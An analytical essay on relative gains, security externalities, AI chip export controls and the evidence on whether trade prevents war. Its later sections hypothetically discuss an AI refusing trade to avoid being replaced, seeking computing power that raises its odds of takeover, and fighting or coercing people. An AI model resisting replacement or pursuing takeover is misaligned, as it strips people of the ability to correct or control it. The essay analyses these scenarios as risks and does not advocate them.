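Kenneth Waltz argued in 1979 that states ask who will gain more from a deal, because no higher authority protects those that fall behind. Joseph Grieco developed the idea in 1988, in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*. Liberal theorists thought states could cooperate if international institutions stopped them from cheating. Grieco replied that a state might refuse a deal even if it expected no cheating, because its partner might gain more.

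His idea fits in a short formula. If V is the state's own gain and W is its rival's, the state values the deal at

V − k(W − V)

where k measures how much it minds each unit by which the rival gains more. A deal that brings the state 6 and its rival 10 is worth 6 − 4k to it, so it accepts only when k is below 1.5.

A different price can make such a deal acceptable. If the rival pays 2 more, each side gains 8 and k no longer matters. Even a state with a k of 3 would accept the deal if the rival paid only 1 more, since 7 − 3 × 2 is positive. Concern for relative gains is therefore a reason to bargain harder, but it stops a trade only if the two sides can't shift the gain between them. This might happen if, for example, they were choosing a shared technical standard that suited one country's factories.

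Read literally, the formula also implies spite, because a state with a k above 0.25 would give up 1 to make its rival lose 5. Grieco thought states wanted only to avoid falling behind, so the formula fits his view better if it counts only gaps in the rival's favor.

In some disputes the distinction between absolute and relative gains disappears. In *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point*, Miller (2024) gives the example of India and China. When both want the same thing, whatever China keeps is a loss for India.

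### When a rival can use its larger gain

Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, explains where k comes from. The states in his model care only about how much they themselves end up with, so they worry about a rival's larger gain only when the rival could use it against them without unacceptable losses.

Suppose the rival's extra 4 would buy enough weapons to seize 12 from the state. Whether the rival attacks depends on what an attack would cost it.

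| | Attack costs the rival 15 | Attack costs the rival 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Rival's net gain from attacking | −3 | 7 |
| State's final gain from the deal | 6 | −6 |
| State's decision | Accept | Refuse |

An observer might conclude that the state has a k of 0 in one case and 3 in the other, although its preferences are the same in both. This is presumably why Belgium does not track what France gains from their trade. Anything that makes attacks more expensive, such as better defenses, can therefore also make trade easier.

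In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, 1993), Grieco called Powell's model constructive but objected that it ignored other reasons to care about relative gains. Hirschman's influence effect could be one, because a partner that has grown stronger may be able to extract concessions without fighting.

### More than two rivals

Duncan Snidal argued in 1991 that relative gains matter most when only two states are involved, and much less as the number of states grows. Suppose a state gains 6 from a deal, the buyer gains 10, and the state compares its gain with the average gain of its rivals. If the buyer is its only rival, the state falls 4 behind. If the buyer is one of ten rivals and the other nine gain nothing, the average rival gains 1, so the state moves 5 ahead of the average.

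Refusing also hurts a state more, because the buyer can go to another seller. The state would then gain nothing, while one rival gained 10 and another gained 6.

Mosher (2003), in *Relative Gains Concerns*, objects that this result depends on inaccurate assumptions, including that states compare the absolute amounts they gain. A gain of 10 matters much more to a rival that has 100 than to one that has 1,000. An average can also hide the danger, because if only one of the ten rivals could invade, the state has little reason to care how it compares with the other nine.

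### How trade frees resources for arms

Joanne Gowa argues that trade has security externalities because it frees resources that a rival can use for its military. Her argument does not require anyone to compare gains. Suppose a rival needs 100 of its 150 units of labor to feed its people, which leaves 50 for its army. If it can instead buy its food with exports that take only 80 units to make, it has 70 left and can increase its army by 40 percent, even if it imports only wheat.

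The wheat exporter earns a profit, but if the buyer is a rival, its larger army threatens the exporter's whole country. The government may therefore want to tax or ban a sale that the exporter wants to make. If the buyer is an ally, its larger army is a benefit, and the government may want to encourage the sale.

The harm a government can prevent depends on what the buyer would do without the sale. Let W′ be what the rival would gain from its next-best source, and h the harm to the seller's country from each unit the rival gains. Refusing makes sense when

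h(W − W′) > V

Suppose V is 6, W is 10 and h is 1. If the rival has no other source, the government should block the sale, because blocking it prevents 10 of harm and gives up 6 of benefit. If the rival could get 7 elsewhere, blocking the sale would prevent only 3 of harm, so the government should allow it.

An equal division of the gains does not solve this problem, although it did for Grieco's state. If each side gains 8, h is 1.25 and the rival has no other source, the sale causes a harm of 10 for a gain of 8, so the government should still refuse.

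### Allies and enemies in the trade records

Gowa and Edward Mansfield tested this argument in 1993 with data on trade between major powers from 1905 to 1985. After accounting for the size of the countries' economies and the distance between them, they found that allies traded more with each other, and that the effect was large and statistically significant. It was stronger when two great powers dominated the world than when there were several. They had predicted this because countries change sides less often in a two-bloc world, so the extra arms are more likely to stay with an ally.

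All the two-bloc years in the data come from the Cold War, though, so the comparison rests on a single rivalry. The blocs also had different economic systems, which would have reduced trade between them anyway. Later studies of alliances and trade had conflicting results. Long (2003), in *Defense Pacts and International Trade*, suggests that they lumped different kinds of alliance together. He found more trade between countries that had promised to defend each other, but not between countries with looser alliances.

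Rivals have also traded heavily. Liberman (1996), in *Trading with the Enemy*, found that trade continued as rivalry worsened between Britain and Germany before 1914 and between the United States and Japan before 1941. He argues that cutting off trade does little for a country's safety when there are several great powers and alliances can change, and that economic conflict can make a rival more dangerous. Japan's response to the oil embargo supports the last point.

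Liberman predicted that fear of relative gains would not hinder economic cooperation after the Cold War. This has held up fairly well for most goods, since the United States and China still trade hundreds of billions of dollars' worth a year, but it has not held up for advanced chips.

Even war does not always end trade. According to *Trade in War*, a book on commerce between enemies, governments weigh the military benefit of a ban against the revenue they would lose and the business that would go to neutral countries. Britain expected a short war in 1914 and at first concentrated on banning goods that Germany could quickly turn into military strength. These were a fifth of the goods it eventually banned, and some trade with its enemies continued until October 1, 1918, six weeks before the Armistice.

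### Selling AI chips to China

The same AI chips can train a model that writes advertisements or one that finds weaknesses in an enemy's computers. The United States has restricted sales of these chips to China since 2022. The Computer & Internet Lawyer's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026) reports that President Trump eased the policy in December 2025 to let Nvidia apply to sell China its H200 chip, which is one generation behind its Blackwell chips.

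The H200 rule contains an almost pure relative-gains limit. According to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, an exporter must show that the computing power it sends to China will not exceed half of what it ships to U.S. customers. If American customers bought twice as much, China could too. Chips that pass through the United States for required testing also face a 25 percent tariff. The tariff resembles a tax on a security externality, though nobody has shown that 25 percent matches the harm.

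Chinese companies could get around limits on chip shipments by renting chips in other countries. In November 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security tried to close this gap with a rule that it said was meant to stop companies from using data centers in third countries this way (BIS, 2026).

According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters have needed a license since November 19 to supply advanced chips if they know a data center will use them to provide "significant" computing to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chip speed, or roughly 760 H200s. Linked data centers count as one, so an operator can't avoid the rule by spreading the work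 among them. Data centers that already served such customers have 90 days to get a license. The rule also requires licenses for many chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because of the risk that buyers there will send the chips elsewhere.

In early December, congressional leaders were preparing to add three more bills to the annual defense bill, as Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports:

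- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, restrict remote access, and give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips.
- The Chip Security Act would require companies to track the location or inventory of advanced chips they ship abroad.
- The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines from ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, and give allied governments 150 days to align their own rules.

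The formula for security externalities shows why these measures are used together. Suppose selling a batch of chips to China would gain the United States 6 and China 10, and h is 1. If China could still get 7 by renting or smuggling chips, a ban would make the United States give up 6 to prevent 3 of harm. If the other measures reduced that 7 to 2, the ban would prevent 8 of harm for the same loss. A ban also prevents less harm as Chinese companies learn to make better chips.

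### China's draft controls

On October 16, 2026, China proposed export controls of its own. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the draft would prohibit exports of 14 more technologies and restrict 26 others. Twenty-three of the 40 concern AI. The draft would prohibit exporting the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve defense or central government functions.

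*China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports* (Chan, 2026) reports official concern about "misuse and abuse" of the technology. The commerce ministry called the revision routine and not aimed at any country, according to *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (Yicai Global, 2026). These reasons fit a security externality better than relative gains, but a government worried about falling behind might also give them.

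According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers running restricted models on computers abroad but not access through an application programming interface (API). A foreign customer who uses a Chinese model through an API gets answers, but the owner keeps the model and can cut the customer off. By contrast, a Chinese company that rents American chips can train a model on them and keep it after the rental ends. This may be why China would leave API access open while the United States is restricting remote access to chips.

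### What the controls achieve

Supporters of chip controls argue that computing power limits how fast China can build AI with military uses, and that China cannot yet replace the best foreign chips. Scissors and Wong (2026) say in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress* that the United States cannot claim to want to win the AI race while protecting loopholes that China can exploit. Even a temporary lead could be valuable if the next few years matter most.

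Opponents of a ban on chip sales to China point out that these sales help pay for the next generation of American chips. A ban also gives Chinese chipmakers a protected market, much as Germany's tariff did for makers of synthetic gasoline, and China can retaliate by restricting rare earth exports. By Copeland's reasoning, Chinese leaders who expected to be cut off permanently would also have less to lose from a conflict over Taiwan.

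Evidence on the effects is limited. Chips have continued to reach China, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, admitted to senators in December that people were smuggling in computers containing them. Nash (2026), in *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties*, reports that federal investigators are looking into unlawful rerouting and that the Commerce Department has restricted seven Asian firms. Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, describes suspicions that Megaspeed, a Singapore company, diverted Nvidia chips to China. Quartz (2026) reports that Chinese companies may also have bought Blackwell chips without the required licenses through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia.

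The commercial cost is easier to see. Faisal reports that Nvidia has stopped selling H200s under license and has told investors to expect no revenue from China, though it still earned $2.4 billion there last quarter from less advanced chips. ASML expects about 20 percent of this year's revenue to come from China.

The Chinese company DeepSeek offers evidence for both sides. It trained its V3 model in 2024 on chips that Nvidia had weakened to comply with the original controls, and the model was nearly as good as the best American ones. But its founder said that year that its main problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. The controls therefore seem to have made progress harder without stopping it, though nobody can observe how far China would have got without them.

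### When an AI or its human partners would refuse

Most ordinary trade with an AI would give neither side much reason to worry. In the example of designs and reports, trade triples what the person has each week but adds only 0.2 percent to what the AI has. If either side had reason to refuse, it would be the AI, because the person might spend the extra income on a better way to switch it off.

People have more reason to refuse when an AI wants something it could not easily get by itself, such as chips or control of a power station. Suppose an AI offers a vaccine worth 100 to people in return for computing power that would raise its chance of taking over by one percentage point. If people would lose 10,000 in a takeover, the expected loss is also 100, and any larger increase in risk would make the trade a bad one. Rival AIs with different goals could lower that risk by restraining the buyer.

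The company selling the computing power might make the trade anyway, because it would earn the whole fee and bear only a small part of the risk, like the wheat exporter. It might also expect a competitor to sell if it refused. Competition among sellers makes relative gains less of an obstacle to trade, but it would also make it harder for people to withhold dangerous goods from an AI. One company's refusal would achieve little unless governments restricted the others too.

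An AI might refuse to sell people a chip design if they could use it to train its replacement. On Powell's reasoning, it would refuse only if people could replace it at an acceptable cost and would want to. A credible promise not to replace it could therefore make the AI more willing to trade. An AI far stronger than people might need no such promise, because nothing they could buy would threaten it, but people would then have the most reason to refuse to trade with it.

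Both sides could also change what they trade. People could pay an AI by donating to causes it favors rather than by giving it computing power, which it could immediately use to make itself stronger. The AI could sell a finished medicine but keep its design method to itself.

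## Does trade make war less likely? The statistical evidence

A government that stops selling to a rival may slow the rival's military buildup, but it also gives the rival less to lose by fighting. Both effects are hard to see in a single case, so researchers have used more than a century of records to test whether countries that trade more fight less.

### Measuring trade and conflict

Most of these studies treat each pair of countries in each year as one observation. Wars are too rare to give clear results, so researchers usually count militarized disputes, in which one country threatens, displays or uses force against another. Many such disputes are minor. Oneal and Russett (2001), in *Causes of Peace*, mention that Peru's navy several times seized American fishing boats in waters Peru claimed, which counts as four on the standard database's five-point scale of hostility. They therefore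 also analyze fatal disputes, in which at least one member of the armed forces died.

Oneal and Russett measure each country's dependence on the other by dividing the trade between them by the size of that country's economy. They use the lower of the two results for the pair, because the country with less to lose is freer to use force. If the trade equals 5 percent of one country's output and 0.2 percent of the other's, the pair's score is 0.2 percent.

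The main difficulty is that peace also causes trade. Suppose friendly pairs of countries trade heavily and have a 1 percent risk of a dispute each year, while hostile pairs trade little and have a 5 percent risk. Heavy traders would then have 80 percent fewer disputes even if trade had no effect. Ignoring distance can bias the results the other way and make trade look dangerous, because neighbors trade more than distant countries do and also have more borders and minorities to fight over.

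### Whether trade reduces disputes or only follows peace

Oneal and Russett tried to separate cause from effect using the order of events. In data on nearly 10,000 pairs of countries from 1885 to 1992, they found that more trade over the previous seven years predicted a lower risk of a fatal dispute, even after accounting for the pair's disputes in those same years. For two neighboring minor powers with little trade and no recent disputes, the risk was 0.86 percent a year. If they traded as much as the most interdependent tenth of neighbors, the risk fell by about a third, to 0.58 percent. A similar rise in democracy lowered the risk by 86 percent, and the statistical evidence for democracy was also stronger.

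The order of events doesn't show conclusively whether trade affects war or war affects trade, because traders may expect a conflict and leave before it starts. Martin, Mayer and Thoenig (2008) found some evidence in *Make Trade Not War?* that trade drops in the three years before a dispute.

The political scientist Katherine Barbieri had reached the opposite conclusion in 1996, finding in data from 1870 to 1938 that extensive economic ties made disputes more likely. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as dependence. Barbieri used each partner's share of a country's total trade, rather than trade with that partner as a share of the country's economy. A country that trades little but does half of its trade with one neighbor scores 50 percent on Barbieri's measure, though that trade might be only 2 percent of its output. Hegre (2005), in *Identifying How Trade Matters in Empirical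 Studies of Interstate Conflict*, disputes how much of the disagreement this explains. Martin and colleagues make the simpler criticism that Barbieri did not control for distance.

A more serious challenge came in 2004, when Omar Keshk, Brian Pollins and Rafael Reuveny estimated the effects of trade on disputes and of disputes on trade together. They found that disputes reduced trade but trade did not reduce disputes. Hegre, Oneal and Russett reanalyzed the data in *Trade Does Promote Peace* (2010) and attributed this result to leaving the distance between countries out of the equation for disputes. When they added it, trade again reduced disputes. The debate continued, with Keshk replying to another critic in 2013.

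Hegre and colleagues also argue from logic that if fighting damages trade, a rational leader must count the damage as a reason not to fight. This is a good argument that trade makes war less likely, but it doesn't show by how much. Russett and Oneal had earlier estimated that a dispute cuts trade between the two countries by only 8 percent, while Martin and colleagues put the immediate loss at more than 35 percent, with a full recovery taking about 17 years. A leader may also care little about losses that fall on merchants.

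Aizenman, Desbordes and Saadaoui (2026), in *Bilateral Conflict Risk and Trade*, confirm that hostility can be expensive. They find large losses of trade from armed conflict and hostility over trade itself, but none from routine diplomatic friction. They estimate that worsening relations over the past decade have put about $334 billion of trade at risk, half of it between the United States and China.

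### Trade with everyone else

Martin and colleagues noticed that a country with many trading partners loses less by fighting one of them, because the others can supply substitutes. In their model, two governments bargain over a dispute, and each knows its own prospects in a war better than the other does. Each exaggerates those prospects to get a better deal, so talks sometimes fail. They fail less often when both sides would lose a lot from war, because more settlements are then better for both than fighting. In the model, trade between the two countries therefore makes war less likely, while trade with other countries makes it more likely.

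They tested this on disputes from 1950 to 2000 that involved at least a display of force. The table gives their estimates for countries less than 1,000 kilometers apart, with trade at its 2000 level and with some of it returned to its 1970 level.

| Trade | Average risk of a dispute in a year |
|---|---|
| All as in 2000 | 4.46% |
| Trade with each other as in 1970 | 4.81% |
| Trade with other countries as in 1970 | 3.41% |
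| Both as in 1970 | 3.67% |

Thirty years of globalization raised the risk of conflict between close neighbors by about a fifth, although trade between those neighbors lowered it. For countries more than 2,000 kilometers apart, the effects were tiny.

Two countries' trade with the rest of the world was linked to a higher risk of war between them in nearly every test. Their trade with each other was linked to a lower risk, but this link was only weakly significant once Martin and colleagues had added all their controls, and it disappeared when they compared each pair only with itself over time. They blame poor trade data for countries in conflict, which would make a real effect harder to detect.

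Jong-Wha Lee and Ju Hyun Pyun used 243,225 observations from the same half-century and reached a different conclusion about trade with other countries. According to their abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Free Trade and Peace* (2019), trade between two countries and their trade with others both promote peace. In a summary for the Cato Institute, they argue that companies prefer to do business in peaceful countries, so a country that fights one trading partner may lose others too. This argument depends on whether disputes reduce trade with third countries. Martin and colleagues found almost no such loss, but other researchers have found larger ones.

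Ito (2025), in *Trade and War, Revisited*, tried to repeat Martin and colleagues' analysis for 1976 to 2014. The same pattern appeared when Ito compared disputes with trade in the same year, but not with trade four years earlier, which is the safer comparison because a dispute cannot reduce past trade. Ito then used a different method that also accounted for how countries are governed. More trade was associated with fewer disputes between two democracies. The link was weaker if one country was authoritarian, and Ito found no link between two authoritarian countries. The same was true of supply chains, in which one country's factories use parts from the other. Ito suggests that voters and companies can punish a democratic leader for fighting an important trading partner, while an authoritarian leader has less reason to listen to them.

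The effect Ito finds is small even between democracies. Doubling trade lowers the annual risk of a dispute by about 0.03 percentage points, compared with an average risk of 0.4 percent for all pairs of countries in the data.

### A natural experiment with air freight

To show that trade causes peace, researchers need something that changes trade for reasons unrelated to politics. Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The “Peace Dividend” of International Trade*, use the spread of air transport. Cheaper flights helped trade most between countries with a long, roundabout sea route. The sea route from Lithuania to Iraq is 14,000 kilometers, while the direct air route is under 3,000. Germany and Norway had a short sea route, so aviation made little difference to their trade.

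If trade promotes peace, disputes should have fallen most between countries like the first pair. Using data from 1962 to 2014, Feng and colleagues found that they did. CSIS's *How Trade Reduces the Risk of War*, which one of them co-wrote, reports that doubling trade between two countries lowered their risk of militarized conflict by about 30 percent. More trade also made governments less likely to regard each other as rivals. A second test, which gave a similar result, used the Soviet Union's opening of its airspace in 1985. Flights between western Europe and East Asia became shorter, and trade increased.

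This is the best evidence so far that trade itself reduces conflict. It depends on the assumption that aviation affected peace only through trade, but planes also carry tourists, diplomats and soldiers. Feng and colleagues report that their result holds up under many checks for other influences. A 30 percent reduction would still leave most of the risk in place. Two countries with a 1 percent risk of conflict each year have about a 40 percent chance of at least one conflict in 50 years. Doubling their trade would reduce that chance to about 30 percent.

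### Investment and alliances

Trade may matter less than other economic ties. Erik Gartzke argued in *The Capitalist Peace* (2007) that open capital markets, economic development and similar foreign policy interests explain peace between countries better than trade or democracy does. Critics later found problems with how he handled missing data and the timing of disputes, and showed that democracy did matter. Their corrections do less damage to his claim about open capital markets.

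*Investing in the Peace*, by Gartzke, Li and Boehmer, gives the reasoning behind that claim. A leader who threatens war frightens investors, who can move their money within hours. Because the threat is expensive, an opponent has reason to believe it, and the two sides can settle without fighting. On this account, economic ties prevent war partly by making threats more informative, even if neither side depends on the other.

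In a 2015 paper, Matthew Jackson and Stephen Nei modeled whole networks of alliances. In their model, maintaining an alliance takes resources, so countries drop any they do not need for defense, which leaves some country open to attack. Without trade, no network is both peaceful and stable. Trade gives countries another reason to keep their allies, which makes stable peace possible. Jackson and Nei also note that wars per pair of countries were about a tenth as frequent from 1960 to 2000 as from 1820 to 1959, while trade and alliances became much denser. This pattern fits their theory, but nuclear weapons and the Cold War arrived at about the same time and could also explain it.

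### What decoupling might do

If trade discourages war, cutting trade between the United States and China should make war between them more likely. *The Fragmentation Paradox* (Mayer, Méjean and Thoenig, 2025) estimates how much more likely by adding a bargaining model, much like the one from 2008, to a detailed model of world trade. The combined model is set up so that any dispute between the two countries would end peacefully at 2018 levels of trade. If the United States then raised the cost of importing Chinese goods by 25 percent, those imports would fall by about two-thirds, and about 3 disputes in 100 would end in war.

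The United States would also gain something, because a country that depends less on its rival loses less in a war and can bargain harder to avoid one. Mayer and colleagues find that the added risk of war usually outweighs these benefits. The best increase in the cost of Chinese imports for the United States would be 13 percent if war is ignored, but is 8 percent once war is taken into account. If relations are already so bad that a dispute has only a 70 percent chance of ending peacefully, modest decoupling begins to make the United States safer on balance, because the war it would be preparing for is fairly likely.

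Méjean gives a similar figure for tariffs in the podcast *The Safety Paradox* (Phillips and Méjean, 2026), saying that a rise of 20 percentage points increases the probability of war by 2 percent. These figures come from simulations that assume a starting level of safety. In the model, the cost of war is about 14 percent of American consumption. Only about 1.3 percentage points of this come from lost trade, and most of the rest comes from destruction. The model leaves out the possibility that a rival will use what it buys to arm itself, so its results apply better to furniture and phones than to advanced AI chips.

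### The First World War

Before 1914, Britain was Germany's largest export market, and European countries traded and invested in one another on a scale they would not reach again for decades. Many people therefore see the First World War as proof that trade does not prevent war.

A single war cannot refute the claim that trade lowers the risk by a third, but the objection still has force. Most studies count a world war and a seized fishing boat in similar ways, and Oneal and Russett left out all but the first year of each world war because the trade data were poor. If trade prevented many small disputes but not the one that killed millions, its average effect would be a poor guide to how much safety it provides.

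Gartzke and Yonatan Lupu replied in 2012 that the war does not count against trade because it began among countries with weaker economic ties. Britain, France and Germany, the most closely linked powers, had settled a series of crises without fighting, including two over Morocco. The crisis of 1914 started between Austria-Hungary and Serbia and then drew in Russia, and alliances brought in the western powers. Serbia's trade fits this account well. Austria-Hungary had bought most of Serbia's exports until a customs dispute began in 1906, after which Serbia found other customers and had less to lose from a conflict with Austria-Hungary.

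The reply explains where the fighting started better than why it spread. Germany supplied nearly half of Russia's imports in 1913, yet declared war on Russia on August 1. It had also encouraged Austria-Hungary to act, and its leaders chose to invade Belgium knowing that Britain might fight. These heavy traders made their own decisions, and trade did not stop them. Alliances also helped spread the war, which is hard to reconcile with Jackson and Nei's model, in which trade makes alliances a source of peace. The safest conclusion is that trade can discourage two countries from starting a quarrel but protects them much less once they expect to fight anyway. This is close to Copeland's point about countries that expect to lose their trade.

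### Trade between groups within a country

In a talk for VoxEU's *Make trade not war?*, Martin describes related research finding that international trade deters severe civil wars but encourages smaller ones. A large war would cut a country off from its markets, while imports make a small one easier to live through.

Saumitra Jha's 2013 study of Indian towns looks at trade between groups that might fight each other. In the Middle Ages, Muslims had an advantage in shipping across the Indian Ocean, partly because the pilgrimage to Mecca was also a great market. Hindu merchants in the ports needed the Muslims' access to this trade. They could not easily copy it, or seize it by attacking their neighbors, because it depended on the Muslims' contacts abroad. Over time, the two communities developed local organizations and customs that helped them share the gains from trade.

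Jha found that towns that had been medieval ports had a fifth as many Hindu-Muslim riots between 1850 and 1950 as similar towns, even though their populations were more mixed. Muslims had stopped dominating the ports' trade some two centuries earlier. Ports might have been more peaceful for other reasons, so Jha also used the location of natural harbors, many of which had since silted up, to predict where medieval trade took place, and the result held. This suggests that trade can create habits and institutions that outlast it, provided people have had generations to build them.

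Jha and Moses Shayo tested the effect of a much smaller economic stake in an experiment published in 2019. Before Israel's 2015 election, they gave randomly chosen voters Israeli or Palestinian financial assets and encouraged them to trade for up to seven weeks, without sending any political messages. These voters became a few percentage points more likely than those who received no assets to vote for parties that favored the peace process. They were also more aware of the economic risks of conflict and less opposed to concessions.

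The assets were assigned at random, so peaceful attitudes could not have caused the investment. Israeli and Palestinian assets had similar effects, so the effect did not depend on having a stake in the other side's economy. Learning what conflict does to one's own economy seems to have been enough to change votes and opinions. But votes and opinions, which were all the experiment measured, are very different from a decision to go to war.

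### From states to AIs

Salib and Goldstein use the link between trade and peace to argue for AI rights, but there is no record of wars between AIs and people to study. The evidence from states is useful only to the extent that the same causes would operate between AIs and people.

Trade could discourage an AI from fighting if war would cause it to lose something valuable that force cannot replace. The ports Jha studied are the most encouraging example, because each community needed a service that the other could neither copy nor steal. An AI might lack that need, because it might be able to assign a lost supplier's work to copies of itself, which a state cannot do. In Martin and colleagues' model, the copies would act like many other trading partners, reducing what the AI would lose by fighting people.

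The evidence also comes mostly from parties that can hurt each other. Hegre (2004), in *Size Asymmetry, Trade, and Militarized Conflict*, finds that trade reduces the incentive to fight most clearly between countries of similar size. The usual measure of how much two parties depend on their trade uses the figure for the less dependent one. The AI in the example of designs and reports would lose little if trade ended, so by this measure it and the person would hardly count as trading partners.

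Peace in these studies means only the absence of threats and violence, which is a low standard for people facing a much stronger AI. Oneal and Russett found that increasing the stronger country's advantage from 1.3:1 to about 50:1 reduced fatal disputes by 71 percent. One likely reason is that weak countries give in without a fight. If people handed over their power stations to an AI because resistance was hopeless, a database of disputes might show no conflict.

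States have also rarely destroyed one another since 1945, and trade eventually recovers after a war, so a government that underestimates its losses from war can learn from the result. A war with an AI might leave no one to trade with afterward. The loss of trade would then be permanent and therefore larger, but the attacker would also have no later revenge to fear. The records don't show how an attacker would weigh the lost trade against the safety from revenge.

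The leaders in the data were all human, and they depended on other humans to fight for them and pay taxes. Ito's results suggest that trade restrains leaders partly because voters and companies can punish them for a war. An AI with its own goals might not answer to anyone in that way, but human leaders still would, so the evidence is a better guide to how people would treat AIs than to how AIs would treat people. The Israeli experiment suggests that voters who owned shares in companies that relied on AIs might be less willing to support an attack on them, but there is no reason to expect that owning shares would change an AI's goals.
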